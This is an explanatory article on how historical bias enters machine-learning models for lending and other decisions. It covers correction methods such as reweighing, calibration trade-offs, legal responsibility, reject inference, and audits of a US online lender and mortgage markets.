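# Bias inherited from historical data, and who is responsible for correcting it

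## How past decisions enter a model, and what correcting them can mean

Banks, employers, hospitals and welfare offices use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, extra medical care or a visit from a fraud inspector. Developers usually build these models by machine learning, in which a computer program works out from a large file of past cases which characteristics went with which results. If the past cases reflect discrimination or inequality, the model can reproduce it in new decisions. Researchers call such a pattern in the data historical bias, and it can be present even when every entry is correct. *A Literature Review on Bias in Supervised Machine Learning* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues, 2024) surveys the research for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA's summary names past decisions, historical exclusion and faulty sampling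 as the main potential source of bias.

Correcting inherited bias is partly a technical problem and partly a question of who is responsible. The people who made the original decisions may have retired. The developer that builds the model is often a different organization from the deployer that uses it on people, and neither may have collected the data. Before asking who should correct such a model, we need to know how past decisions enter it and what a correction would involve.

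### From records to decisions

A hypothetical lender has files on 1,000 past applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. Its loan officers approved 300 applicants from group A and 150 from group B. A developer turns the files into a table with one row per applicant. Most columns are features, such as income, postcode and years in the same job. One column is the label, the outcome a model will be trained to predict, which here is the officers' decision to approve or deny the loan.

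The training program then starts with a rule that converts the features into a score between 0 and 1, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts the rule until the disagreement stops shrinking. It is looking for the function f that minimizes the average of J(f(x), y), where x is an applicant's features, y is the label, and J is a loss function that measures the gap between score and label. The developer checks the result on rows held back from training and chooses a threshold above which a score means approval. The deployer applies the rule to new people, and their results become rows in the next training file.

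This procedure does not distinguish good reasons for past decisions from bad ones. If group were the only feature, the rule with the smallest squared error would score every applicant from A at 0.60 and every applicant from B at 0.30, because those are the old approval rates. With more features, the scores distinguish applicants more finely, but the rule still gives weight to whatever predicted approval, whether the officers were responding to debts or accents.

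A common first check on such a lender is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favorable decisions divided by the reference group's. Here it is 30% divided by 60%, or 0.5. Under a rule of thumb that US employment agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. With A's approvals unchanged, the lender would have had to approve 240 applicants from B to reach 0.8. But a ratio of 0.5 could result either from prejudiced officers or from an honest assessment of two groups with very different incomes. Telling these apart requires knowing how the file came about.

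### Four routes into the data

Suresh and Guttag (2019) argue in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that "biased data", the common explanation for these problems, is too broad a term to help in choosing a remedy. In their illustration, an engineer finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's because it was trained on too few pictures of women. She collects more, and the detector improves. Her colleague tries the same remedy on a model that rates few women as suitable job candidates, but adding many more records of women changes nothing. His model was trained on scores given by human assessors, and the new records contain the same prejudice as the old ones.

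The colleague's problem comes from the first route, biased labels. Suppose that 75 of the B applicants whom the invented lender refused had finances that the officers would have accepted from an A applicant. Their rows are still labeled "denied", and the model treats each label as a correct answer. Doubling the file with records from the same officers would add 75 more wrong labels. Testing the model on held-back rows would not expose the problem, because the same officers produced those labels. Labels other than decisions can be biased in the same way. Suresh and Guttag mention arrests, which developers use as a proxy for crime, and prescriptions of pain medication, used as a proxy for pain. If police or doctors treat groups differently, the model will too. Sometimes the best fix is a different label, as happened with an algorithm in US health care.

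Bias can also enter a model through proxies, variables that stand in for another variable. The law-journal article *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* describes a bank whose model predicts more defaults among divorced people. US law forbids refusing a loan because of marital status. But a change of surname and the number of joint accounts both correlate with divorce, and they predict default only because of that correlation. Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that blocking the obvious proxies does little good, because the trained model will use less obvious ones instead. A protected trait can also be a proxy itself, as Kamiran and Calders (2011) show in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* with the example of a mortgage lender. It matters a good deal to the lender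 whether an applicant's family would help with repayments after a job loss, but the lender cannot observe this. If family support varies with ethnicity, ethnicity becomes a useful proxy for it. Using ethnicity would improve the lender's forecasts and profits, but it would still be illegal.

Records can also be missing more often for some groups than for others. If the developer drops the officers' decisions as a label and uses repayment instead, the lender has labels only for the 450 people who got a loan, and none for the other 200 applicants from A and 350 from B. Statisticians call these selective labels, and an audit of a US online lender shows how much can depend on them. The gap is hard to fill because, as *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) points out, a bank is unlikely to lend to people who failed its risk assessment just to find out whether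 the assessment was fair. Some groups are also scarce in the data. Data from smartphone apps under-represent older and poorer people, and even a perfectly drawn sample contains few members of a group that makes up 5% of the population, so the model's estimates for them are less reliable. More data can fix scarcity, though not biased labels, if it covers the right people.

The last route is the hardest to think about because the data contain no errors. Suppose the lender had funded all 1,000 applicants and accurately recorded that 350 from A and 275 from B repaid. If applicants from B earn less because employers have held them back, a model trained on those records will still favor A, even though the lender used the right label. Suresh and Guttag use the example of an image search for "CEO". Women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 in 2018, and better measurement cannot settle whether the search results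 should show that proportion.

When the pandemic cancelled England's school-leaving examinations in 2020, the examinations regulator, Ofqual, standardized grades with an algorithm that tied each school's results to its earlier ones. Wachter and colleagues argue that the algorithm worked as its designers intended, but that it capped the grades of strong pupils at schools with weak records based on how other pupils had performed in earlier years, and that this disproportionately affected poorer and ethnic-minority pupils. After a public outcry, the authorities switched to teachers' predictions, which removed the cap but did not address the unequal schooling that the old results had accurately recorded.

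### Why deleting the column fails

Removing the race or sex column from the data is the obvious remedy, but it can make decisions harder on the disadvantaged group. Suppose the lender's town in the example has two districts, with 400 of the B applicants and 100 of the A applicants living in the east, and the reverse in the west. The officers approved 60% of A and 30% of B in both districts. The developer now deletes the group column and trains a model on district alone. The officers had approved 180 of the 500 applicants in the east, or 36%, and 270 of the 500 in the west, or 54%. If the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of approval is at least one-half, it accepts everyone in the west and refuses everyone in the east. It then lends to 400 applicants from A and 100 from B, and the adverse impact ratio drops from 0.5 under the prejudiced officers to 0.25 under a model with no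 access to group membership.

Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, on four real public datasets, with and without the sensitive column. The sensitive column was sex in the two census datasets and the share of Black residents in the dataset on crime in US communities. They measured the gap, in percentage points, between the two groups' rates of favorable predictions.

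| Dataset | Gap with the column | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| US census income | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| Communities and crime | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch census 2001 | 34.91 | 17.92 |

Deleting the group column nearly halved the gap in the Dutch census data and did little elsewhere; in the US income data the gap grew slightly. Also removing the columns most closely correlated with group membership narrows the gap further but lowers accuracy. Proxies are only one of the four routes, and deleting the group column does not correct a prejudiced label, supply missing repayment records or raise wages. It also removes the information the lender needs to compute the adverse impact ratio.

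Deleting the protected trait does address one legal concern, disparate treatment. US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule burdens a protected group without adequate justification. A model that marked applicants down for belonging to B would be a case of disparate treatment. So would the district rule, if the lender had chosen districts in order to keep B out. If the lender chose them innocently, a challenger would have to argue disparate impact, and the lender could reply that the rule serves a legitimate business need. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) examined employment discrimination and concluded that disparate impact is the main legal route against bias that a model has picked up from its data, because in most such cases nobody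 intended it.

Someone correcting a model has to consider the protected trait to avoid disparate impact, but has to ignore it to avoid disparate treatment. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone calls this a paradox and suggests altering the training data before the model learns from them, rather than blocking the sensitive information or letting it through unchanged.

### Reweighing the records

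One method for doing so comes from Kamiran and Calders and needs only arithmetic. It leaves every label alone and changes how much each record counts in training. The weight is the frequency that a combination of group and outcome would have if the two were unrelated, divided by the frequency that it actually has:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

Half of the applicants in the lender's file come from A, and 45% of all applicants were approved. If approval had nothing to do with group, approved applicants from A would make up 0.5 × 0.45, or 22.5%, of the file. They make up 30%, so each of their records gets a weight of 0.225/0.30 = 0.75. The weights for the other three combinations of group and outcome are calculated in the same way.

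| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 300 | 0.75 | 225 |
| A, denied | 200 | 1.375 | 275 |
| B, approved | 150 | 1.5 | 225 |
| B, denied | 350 | 0.786 | 275 |

Both groups now have a weighted approval rate of 45%, the overall rate is unchanged, and the adverse impact ratio in the training file is 1. Guessing an applicant's group no longer helps a program minimize the weighted loss. The finished model's decisions on new applicants may still differ somewhat between groups, but the gap is usually much smaller than without the weights.

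Reweighing needs the sensitive column, at least during training, so a lender that deleted the column as a precaution can no longer use it. The method also assumes that both groups would have had the same approval rate in a fair past. If the 75 applicants from B whom the officers refused unjustly were the only victims, and no applicant from A had received undue favor, an accurate file would show 300 approvals for A and 225 for B, a ratio of 0.75. Reweighing also raises B to 225, but it lowers A to 225. And because it doesn't distinguish unjust refusals from justified ones, it gives those 75 applicants the same weight of 0.786 as the 275 whom the officers were right to refuse.

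### Correcting before, during or after training

Reweighing is one of the corrections that developers make before training. Another, which Kamiran and Calders call massaging, changes the labels themselves. The number of pairs to change is the gap between the groups' approval rates, multiplied by the sizes of the two groups and divided by the total number of applicants: 0.30 × 500 × 500 / 1,000 = 75. The developer ranks the applicants with a preliminary model, then relabels the 75 denied applicants from B who came closest to approval as "approved" and the 75 approved applicants from A who came closest to denial as "denied".

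Corrections during training change what the program minimizes. To the ordinary loss the developer adds a penalty for the gap between groups:

minimize: average loss + λ × |approval rate of A − approval rate of B|

The number λ sets how heavily a gap counts against a model. Suppose the lender has two candidate models. One disagrees with 15% of the past decisions and has a gap of 30 points, and the other disagrees with 20% and has a gap of 5. At λ = 0, the program selects the first. The totals are equal at λ = 0.2, and above that value the program selects the second. Somebody has to choose λ, and even when it is stored as a technical setting, that choice is a judgment about how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

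After training, the developer or the deployer can leave the model as it is and change the decision rule, approving applicants from A who score at least c_A and applicants from B who score at least c_B. The lender could set the two cut-offs so that the 225 highest-scoring applicants in each group get loans. This loses little accuracy because the decisions that change are the borderline ones. It also makes the use of group membership obvious when decisions are made, and Kamiran and Calders ruled it out for their own methods, partly because a firm may face legal claims of "reverse discrimination". The families of methods overlap somewhat. The online text *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* notes that resampling the data, for instance, falls between correcting before training and correcting during it.

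Correction methods differ in who can use them. Reweighing requires the training records, and adding a fairness penalty requires control over training. A deployer that has bought a finished model from a vendor usually has neither, so it can only move the cut-offs or stop using the model. A developer can also train many models and look for one that performs about as well with a smaller gap between groups, as fair-lending teams at US banks have started to do.

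Kamiran and Calders proved that if a model reproduces the file perfectly and the number of approvals has to stay the same, closing the gap lowers accuracy by at least twice the product of the two groups' shares and the gap. For the lender that is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30, or 15 percentage points. This amounts to 150 records out of 1,000, the same 75 promotions and 75 demotions as in massaging. Accuracy here means agreement with the loan officers, so if their decisions were prejudiced, part of the loss comes from no longer repeating them. Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on high accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process. In practice the loss can be small. On the US income data, a method that duplicates or drops borderline records cut a decision tree's gap from 16.48 points to 3.32, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%.

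### Calibration against equal errors

So far the target has been equal approval rates. Many people would rather require a model to be equally good for both groups, but this has two incompatible meanings. One is calibration, where people with the same score have the same rate of the outcome, whatever their group. The other is equal error rates, under which the model wrongly rejects the same proportion of each group among people who would repay, and wrongly approves the same proportion of each group among people who would default.

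In the version of the example where the lender funded everybody, 350 applicants from A and 275 from B repaid. A new model scores 300 of the A applicants and 150 of the B applicants at 0.9, and everyone else at 0.4. The model is calibrated, because in each group 90% of those who score 0.9 repay (270 from A and 135 from B), as do 40% of those who score 0.4 (80 from A and 140 from B). If the lender approves only the applicants who score 0.9, it turns away 80 of the 350 good borrowers from A (23%) and 140 of the 275 from B (51%). It also lends to 20% of the defaulters from A, compared with 7% of those from B. A creditworthy applicant from B is therefore more than twice as likely to be refused as one from A, even though the scores are calibrated for both groups.

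Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that better engineering cannot remove the conflict. They replace equal error rates with a slightly more general demand, that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and that people who would default do so too. The heart of the matter fits in a line. Let p be the share of a group that repays (its base rate), y the average score of its repayers and x the average score of its defaulters. In a calibrated model the average score of the whole group equals p, so

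x(1 − p) + yp = p, and therefore x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p).

If both groups have the same x and the same y, the left-hand side of the second equation is the same for both, so their base rates must be equal too. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where the division is undefined. In that case every defaulter scores 0, every repayer scores 1, and the model predicts perfectly. If base rates are unequal and the model is imperfect, one of the conditions must fail. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that all the conditions can be approximately met only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

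COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending for US courts, became the subject of a public dispute when journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The tool's defenders answered that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in both groups. Both findings can be true of the same tool, and a conflict of this kind is bound to arise where arrest rates differ between groups. An auditor who reports only one of the two measures is therefore choosing which kind of fairness to assess, and a vendor can nearly always find some measure on which its product looks fair.

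### Measures that keep the past and measures that change it

Wachter and colleagues have a more basic objection to both demands. They call a fairness measure bias-preserving if a model that predicts its labels without error always satisfies it. Suppose a model copied all 1,000 of the loan officers' decisions exactly. It would make no errors in either group, so it would pass any test of equal errors or calibration, but it would still approve applicants from B half as often as applicants from A. Bias-preserving measures can detect bias that a model adds to the record, but not bias that was already there. Wachter and colleagues classify 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 survey of the field as bias-preserving, though two of the 13 qualify only where perfect prediction is possible without explicit use of the protected trait.

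Wachter and colleagues contrast bias-preserving measures with ones they call bias-transforming, most of which compare rates of decisions instead of rates of error. The simplest is demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups. A conditional version requires equal rates among people who are alike in some respect, such as salary. Anyone who uses such a measure has to state which differences between groups may count, and they see this as the advantage, because regulators and applicants can then dispute the choice. Their argument rests on EU non-discrimination law, which they read as aiming at substantive equality, or equal chances in practice. On this reading, a firm that adopts a bias-preserving measure where past discrimination is well established may give claimants evidence against it.

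Lenders and doctors can seriously object that they need accurate predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if scores are not calibrated, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat two people with the same score differently according to their group, which would be little improvement. In medicine, sex and race can matter when interpreting a patient's symptoms, and Suresh and Guttag consider predictions that ignore group inappropriate there. In credit, the correction can harm the people it was meant to help. If the lender with the calibrated model gives 225 loans to each group, the 75 extra borrowers from B all have a score of 0.4, and about 45 of them will default. Wachter and colleagues themselves acknowledge that blindly enforcing equal approval rates could push more people from disadvantaged groups into bankruptcy.

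How strongly a lending model's accuracy counts against correcting it depends on the label, the outcome the model is trained to predict. If the label is repayment and the repayment records are good, the argument from accuracy is strong, and a correction that ignores it will hurt borrowers. The argument has almost no force when the model predicts what loan officers used to decide, since accuracy then measures only agreement with the officers. Most real cases fall in between, because a lender has repayment records only for applicants whom its officers or earlier models approved, so it cannot fully support the claim that its predictions are right for everyone else.

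Accuracy does not always settle the matter, even when nobody disputes it. Insurers had good evidence that male drivers cause more accidents, so they charged women less. In March 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that they had to stop doing this from December 21, 2012. Kamiran and Calders cite the ruling as a case where the law requires a model to ignore a real pattern in its data, even if that makes the model less accurate.

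### Three senses of "responsible"

People who ask who is responsible for a biased model may mean who caused the bias, who is legally liable for it, or who has a duty to fix it. These are often different parties. In the lender's case, the officers who turned down 75 applicants from B caused part of the gap, and employers who underpaid B caused another part. A vendor that trained a model on the file without examining it caused neither part, but it spread the effects to thousands of new applicants. The lender alone might be legally liable, because it made the decisions that applicants can challenge in court. The vendor, which the applicants have never heard of, may be best placed to repair the model.

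Making whoever caused a bias responsible for correcting it sometimes works when the labels are biased. It fails when the records accurately describe an unequal world, because the causes are spread over generations of employers, schools and landlords, and a lender can say with some justice that it only recorded what happened. Several scholars of EU equality law have argued that the duty to correct should not depend on who caused the inequality. Wachter and colleagues report that De Vos, Tobler and Fredman hold that the ban on indirect discrimination (roughly the European counterpart of disparate impact) already implies a duty to act in advance, for companies as well as public bodies, whether or not the institution brought about the inequality. Wachter and colleagues add that no general duty of this sort was established law when they wrote in 2021, and that its content remained open.

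A court can hold an organization liable for discrimination and order it to compensate one applicant without requiring it to correct the model. Fredman argues that a finding of discrimination should therefore also oblige the offender to restructure its practice, and Italy and Ireland have rules under which a defendant who loses such a case must end the discriminatory practice. Even so, someone first has to notice the pattern and bring a claim, which is difficult for an applicant who sees only their own refusal and has no access to other applicants' files.

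The argument against a duty without fault is that people who did nothing wrong would lose loans. If the lender can make only 450 loans, 75 more for B means 75 fewer for A. EU law allows such measures within limits, subject to a proportionality test. The argument in favor is mostly practical, because the officers are gone and the lender has no control over the employers, but the lender and its vendor choose the data the next model will learn from.

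## Consumer loans: an audit of a US online lender

The invented lender had repayment records for only 450 of its 1,000 applicants, and real lenders often know less. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses the 2012 files of LendingClub, a US platform for personal loans. These files hold 390,644 applications but only 53,367 loans with a known outcome. LendingClub made no loans on the 180,903 applications with scores below 660, so its files don't show whether those applicants would have repaid.

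Because of a gap like this, a lender can go on refusing a group indefinitely. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 80%. Two hundred of its applicants have short credit files, and 170 of them (85%) would repay. The loan officers distrusted such applicants and funded only 10, of whom 7 repaid. A model trained on those records estimates that short-file applicants have a 70% chance of repaying, so the lender refuses them all. If 10 borrowers were drawn at random from the 200, seven or fewer would repay nearly a fifth of the time, so chance alone could produce this error. The refusals produce no new repayment records, and the estimate stays at 70%. Had all 10 repaid, the lender would have overestimated the group's chance of repaying, lent to more of them and soon discovered its error. Lenders therefore tend to correct estimates that are too high but not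 those that are too low.

Selective labels can also make a model too generous. If the officers chose their ten borrowers carefully, after telephoning each applicant's employer, but did not record the calls, the model will treat those ten as typical of everyone with a short file. We therefore cannot infer from past officers' prejudice which way the resulting model will err.

### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

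Credit analysts usually fill in the missing outcomes with estimates and train the model on the completed file, a method called reject inference. The crudest version marks every refused applicant as a defaulter. In other versions, a first model trained on approved borrowers scores the refused ones, and the analyst turns those scores into labels, sometimes lowering them on the assumption that the officers had good reasons to refuse. In the example, the first model would assign a 70% chance of repayment to the 190 short-file applicants whom the officers refused. The second model would then learn the same 70% from what looks like 200 records instead of 10.

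A lender has to fund some people it would normally refuse to find out whether reject inference works. Few lenders do, but Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, once approved 1,967 applications at random. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, compared these with 39,579 loans that Monedo had approved in the normal way. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on payments on 66% of the random loans, compared with 39% of the normal ones. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, which implies that between 16% and 27% of the people it refused would have repaid.

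Kozodoi and colleagues then tested nine corrections on the random loans. One of their measures was the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, where random guessing scores 0.5. A model that ignored the refused applicants scored 0.798. Marking them all as defaulters lowered this to 0.668, and the best method, which Kozodoi and colleagues had designed, raised it to 0.817. Averaged over several measures, only four of the nine beat the uncorrected model. The best method begins by discarding the refused applicants who least resemble past borrowers, because guesses about them are unreliable, and that step contributed most of the gain. This makes sense for prediction, but it discards the people the lender knows least about, who in the example would include most of those with short files.

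Without random loans, a lender cannot check its guesses about how rejected applicants would have repaid. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) notes that when approval depended on information missing from the file, reject inference rests entirely on expert judgment, and nobody can test whether the chosen model is appropriate. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some specialists attribute any benefit from the method to chance, while others consider it good practice that brings moderate gains.

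Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, explains why more sophisticated statistics may not help. One way to recover missing outcomes is to find a characteristic that predicts repayment but played no direct part in the decision to lend. A competent lender will already have used whatever predicts repayment, so no such characteristic remains. Bücker reanalyzed a German bank's file of 9,780 applications, 4,000 of them accepted, and found no suitable characteristic. A second, much larger credit file gave the same result.

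The remaining option is to make some loans in order to learn from them. In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) simulated lenders that approve more applicants where their predictions are least certain, and found that this could narrow gaps between groups without reducing the lender's overall gain. They distinguish this from affirmative action because the extra loans depend on the model's uncertainty, not on group membership. But it makes decisions partly random, so two people with the same finances may get different answers, and Lee and colleagues warn that this could breach non-discrimination law. Some of the extra borrowers will also default, though choosing them carefully can reduce the number of extra loans needed. In Mansouri's experiments, which hid known repayment outcomes, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes, chosen for how much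 they mattered, removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about a model's largest errors. Revealing the same number at random removed 16%.

### Short credit files

People with short ("thin") credit files have a further problem that would remain even if the lender had funded everybody. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 75% chance. The first group has long files, so a lender that requires at least a 90% chance can tell the two halves apart and lends to the more reliable half. The second group's files are too short to tell the halves apart, so everyone gets the average score of 85% and the lender refuses them all. The scores are accurate on average in both groups and no label is wrong, yet half of the second group are refused loans that equally reliable people in the first group receive.

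In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that widely used US credit scores predicted default less precisely for historically under-served groups. The imprecision came mainly from the underlying credit reports, such as files with little credit history, rather than from the design of the scoring model, including the rule against using race. A single missed payment years ago can weigh heavily in a file that holds little else. Blattner told Stanford HAI, her university's institute for human-centered AI, that lenders are working with data "flawed for all sorts of historical reasons." A developer cannot fix this by retraining the model on the same reports, because the missing information was never collected.

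### Comparing what the lender earned

*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) audits a large US online lending platform, which it does not name. The platform provided records of 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019, including every monthly repayment and all the variables its model used. It also provided 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including those it refused. Software made all the approval and pricing decisions.

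US law forbids lenders to collect race or gender on such loans, so the platform had inferred both. For race it used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with their address:

P(race | surname, place) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and that a neighborhood is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The probability that someone with that surname who lives there is Black is (0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8. In the audit, this borrower counts as 0.8 of a Black borrower and 0.2 of a white one. The platform estimated gender from first names in a similar way. BISG, the method used for race, is rough, since a Black borrower with a common surname in a mostly white district counts mostly as white. It also produced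 no estimate for 14.6% of the borrowers. US regulators still use it. Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that such estimates understate racial gaps, so the true gaps at the platform may be larger than those they report.

Their test rests on an idea from the economics of discrimination. If a lender prices risk correctly, riskier borrowers pay more interest, the extra interest covers the extra defaults, and the lender earns about the same on every group. Take 100 one-year loans of $1,000 at 20% interest. If 10 borrowers pay nothing back, the lender collects 90 × $1,200 = $108,000 and earns 8%. If 12 pay nothing back, it collects $105,600 and earns 5.6%, and it would have had to charge the second group about 22.7% to earn the same 8%. A low return therefore means that a group got its loans cheaply for the risk it posed, and a high return means that it was overcharged. For loans repaid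 monthly over three years the corresponding measure is the internal rate of return, the monthly rate r at which

amount lent = c₁/(1 + r) + c₂/(1 + r)² + … + c₃₆/(1 + r)³⁶,

where c₁ is what the group as a whole paid back in the first month, and so on. Coots and colleagues converted this rate to an annual one.

| Borrowers | Defaulted | Average rate charged (APR) | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
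| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

Returns on loans to Black borrowers suggest that the platform charged them too little for the risk, even though they paid 0.8 percentage points more than white borrowers. An auditor who looked only at rates might instead suspect discrimination against Black borrowers. Women defaulted less often than men but paid almost the same rate, and the platform earned more from them.

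Comparing default rates alone would also mislead. A lender that accepts everyone with less than a 10% risk of default applies the same rule to all applicants, but if most of its borrowers in one group have a 2% risk and most in another have a 9% risk, the second group will default more often. Comparing borrowers who are alike in every variable the model uses would not help either. The model does not use race, so this comparison would find no effect of race even if the model's risk estimates were wrong for a whole group.

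Lenders may also want a higher return from risky borrowers because they dislike risk. This platform did, and it showed the researchers one of the curves it used to set its target returns. But its targets for Black borrowers and for men were among the highest, and it lost a larger share of the money it lent to both groups, so loans to them should have been slightly more profitable than the rest. Coots and colleagues also considered whether Black borrowers and men were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. They estimated the returns if every approved applicant had taken the first offer, and found the same gaps.

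### A blind model that erred in the unexpected direction

The platform would not share its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the 2019 loans, using the platform's variables and no information about race or gender. This "blind" model's predictions matched actual defaults well for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but the model clearly underestimated risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. The platform's own model probably made the same errors, because among borrowers charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

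A race-blind model has to give the same score to everyone with the same file. Suppose a fifth of the people with a particular file are Black and the rest are white, and that 14% of the Black borrowers and 10% of the white borrowers default. The model learns the average, 10.8%, which is 0.8 points too high for white borrowers and 3.2 points too low for Black borrowers. The audit cannot establish why borrowers with the same file default at different rates. Coots and colleagues suggest that one reason may be help from family and friends, which lenders cannot observe. If past discrimination left Black families with less money to lend each other, it would lead this model to underestimate Black borrowers' risk, an error in their favor.

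The model exaggerated risk for women but not for Black borrowers, although many people expect a model trained on an unequal past to exaggerate the risk of the disadvantaged group. Coots and colleagues cite similar errors elsewhere, including studies in which consumer credit scores underestimated Black borrowers' risk and a study of subprime borrowers in which the scores overestimated women's. These findings do not mean that American credit serves Black borrowers well. They paid more than white borrowers on average, and a cheap loan that ends in default still harms the borrower.

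Coots and colleagues then trained a second model that included the estimates of race and gender, and its predictions matched actual defaults for every group. Using it would lower the approval rate by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 for men, and raise it by about 1 point for the other racial groups and 1.5 for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 for men, and hardly change for anyone else. This correction would therefore help women but leave Black applicants with fewer loans and higher interest rates.

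Using race or sex to recalibrate the model would also be illegal, as disparate treatment, although leaving the gaps in place might amount to disparate impact. Congress wrote the main fair-lending statutes, in 1968 and 1974, to address prejudice among individual loan officers, and a ban on considering race or sex was a natural remedy for that. When the lending decision is made by software, the same ban stops the platform, the only party that could recalibrate this model, from using race or sex to do so. The platform could look for other variables that explain the difference between groups, but Coots and colleagues do not know which ones would work or whether the platform could collect them.

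Even if the second model were legal, it is unclear whether a lender should use it. The profit test judges fairness by repayment, so a loan counts as fairly priced when its price matches the risk, whatever caused that risk. Someone who thinks lenders should not pass on the effects of past discrimination would not consider the cheaper loans to Black borrowers unjust. Correcting the scores is much easier to justify for women, whom the model overcharged for risks they did not pose.

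### What returns cannot reveal

Refused applicants produce no returns, so the test covers loan pricing but not approval decisions. Coots and colleagues give the example of a lender that turns away minority applicants at random and treats the rest fairly. Its returns would be equal across groups, so it would pass the test. Selective labels also affect the approval forecasts. Both rebuilt models were trained only on funded loans, so the predicted fall of 3 points for Black applicants depends partly on guesses about people the platform had never lent to.

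The figures also come from one lender and one year, and most of these borrowers were repaying during the pandemic, which may have affected groups differently. But a regulator can run the test without seeing the model, using only repayment records and estimates of race and gender.

### Findings from mortgages

The best evidence on approvals comes from mortgages, where lenders must report each applicant's race. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) examines whether lenders treat applicants of different races differently when their finances are the same. The 2024 working-paper version used nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white ones, a gap of about 9 points before rounding. Most applications went through government-run underwriting software, which is not allowed to consider race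 or neighborhood. Among applicants who got the same recommendation from the software, the gap was 4.3 points. It fell to 2 points when the researchers also accounted for credit score, debt, income, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and the lender. A well-known study of the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points in a similar comparison.

Part of the last 2 points may also reflect finances and not race. The software recommended refusal 1.5 points more often for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical recorded data. Race was not one of its inputs, so the difference must have come from something else, such as savings. The gap was also close to zero at the least strict lenders and widest at the strictest, as one would expect if strict lenders were reacting to weaknesses that the data do not show. This fits the audit, since in both markets Black and white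 borrowers who look alike on the recorded variables differ in ways that matter for repayment.

Bhutta and colleagues doubt the value of profit tests in the mortgage market. Researchers have rarely had profit figures for mortgages and have used defaults instead. Defaults are a poor measure of profit when the government guarantees most loans and some groups repay early more often than others. Coots and colleagues avoided this problem because they had data on the actual payments on loans without such guarantees. The two studies also test for different things, so a lender whose software applies the same mistaken rule to everybody would pass the mortgage study's test but fail the audit's.

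The clash with earlier work on mortgage pricing is harder to resolve. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019 working paper, published in a finance journal in 2022) examined mortgages for which two government-backed companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, set a price for the credit risk, so any further difference in interest could not reflect the risk of default. Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home and 0.036 more on refinancing, or $765 million a year in total. Online lenders did not eliminate the gap, possibly because their software charged more where competition was weak. Bhutta and colleagues found an unexplained difference of only 0.01 points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic ones. On a $200,000 loan, those differences come to $20 and $40 a year, compared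 with roughly $158 for the 0.079-point gap.

Bartlett worked on both the pricing study, which found that Black borrowers were overcharged for mortgages, and the audit, which found that they were undercharged for consumer loans. Both findings can be right because a mortgage lender that has passed on the risk of default can still overcharge people who don't compare offers, whereas the audited platform lost money when it misjudged who would repay.

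Better prediction alone would probably not close these gaps. More sophisticated models could slightly reduce differences in mortgage refusals, according to a 2022 study by Fuster and colleagues, cited by Bhutta and colleagues. In the audit, adding race and gender corrected the average error for each group but barely improved the model's ability to rank individuals, which rose from 0.665 to 0.667 on the scale used for Monedo's loans. This agrees with Blattner and Nelson's finding that the main thing missing is information about individuals.

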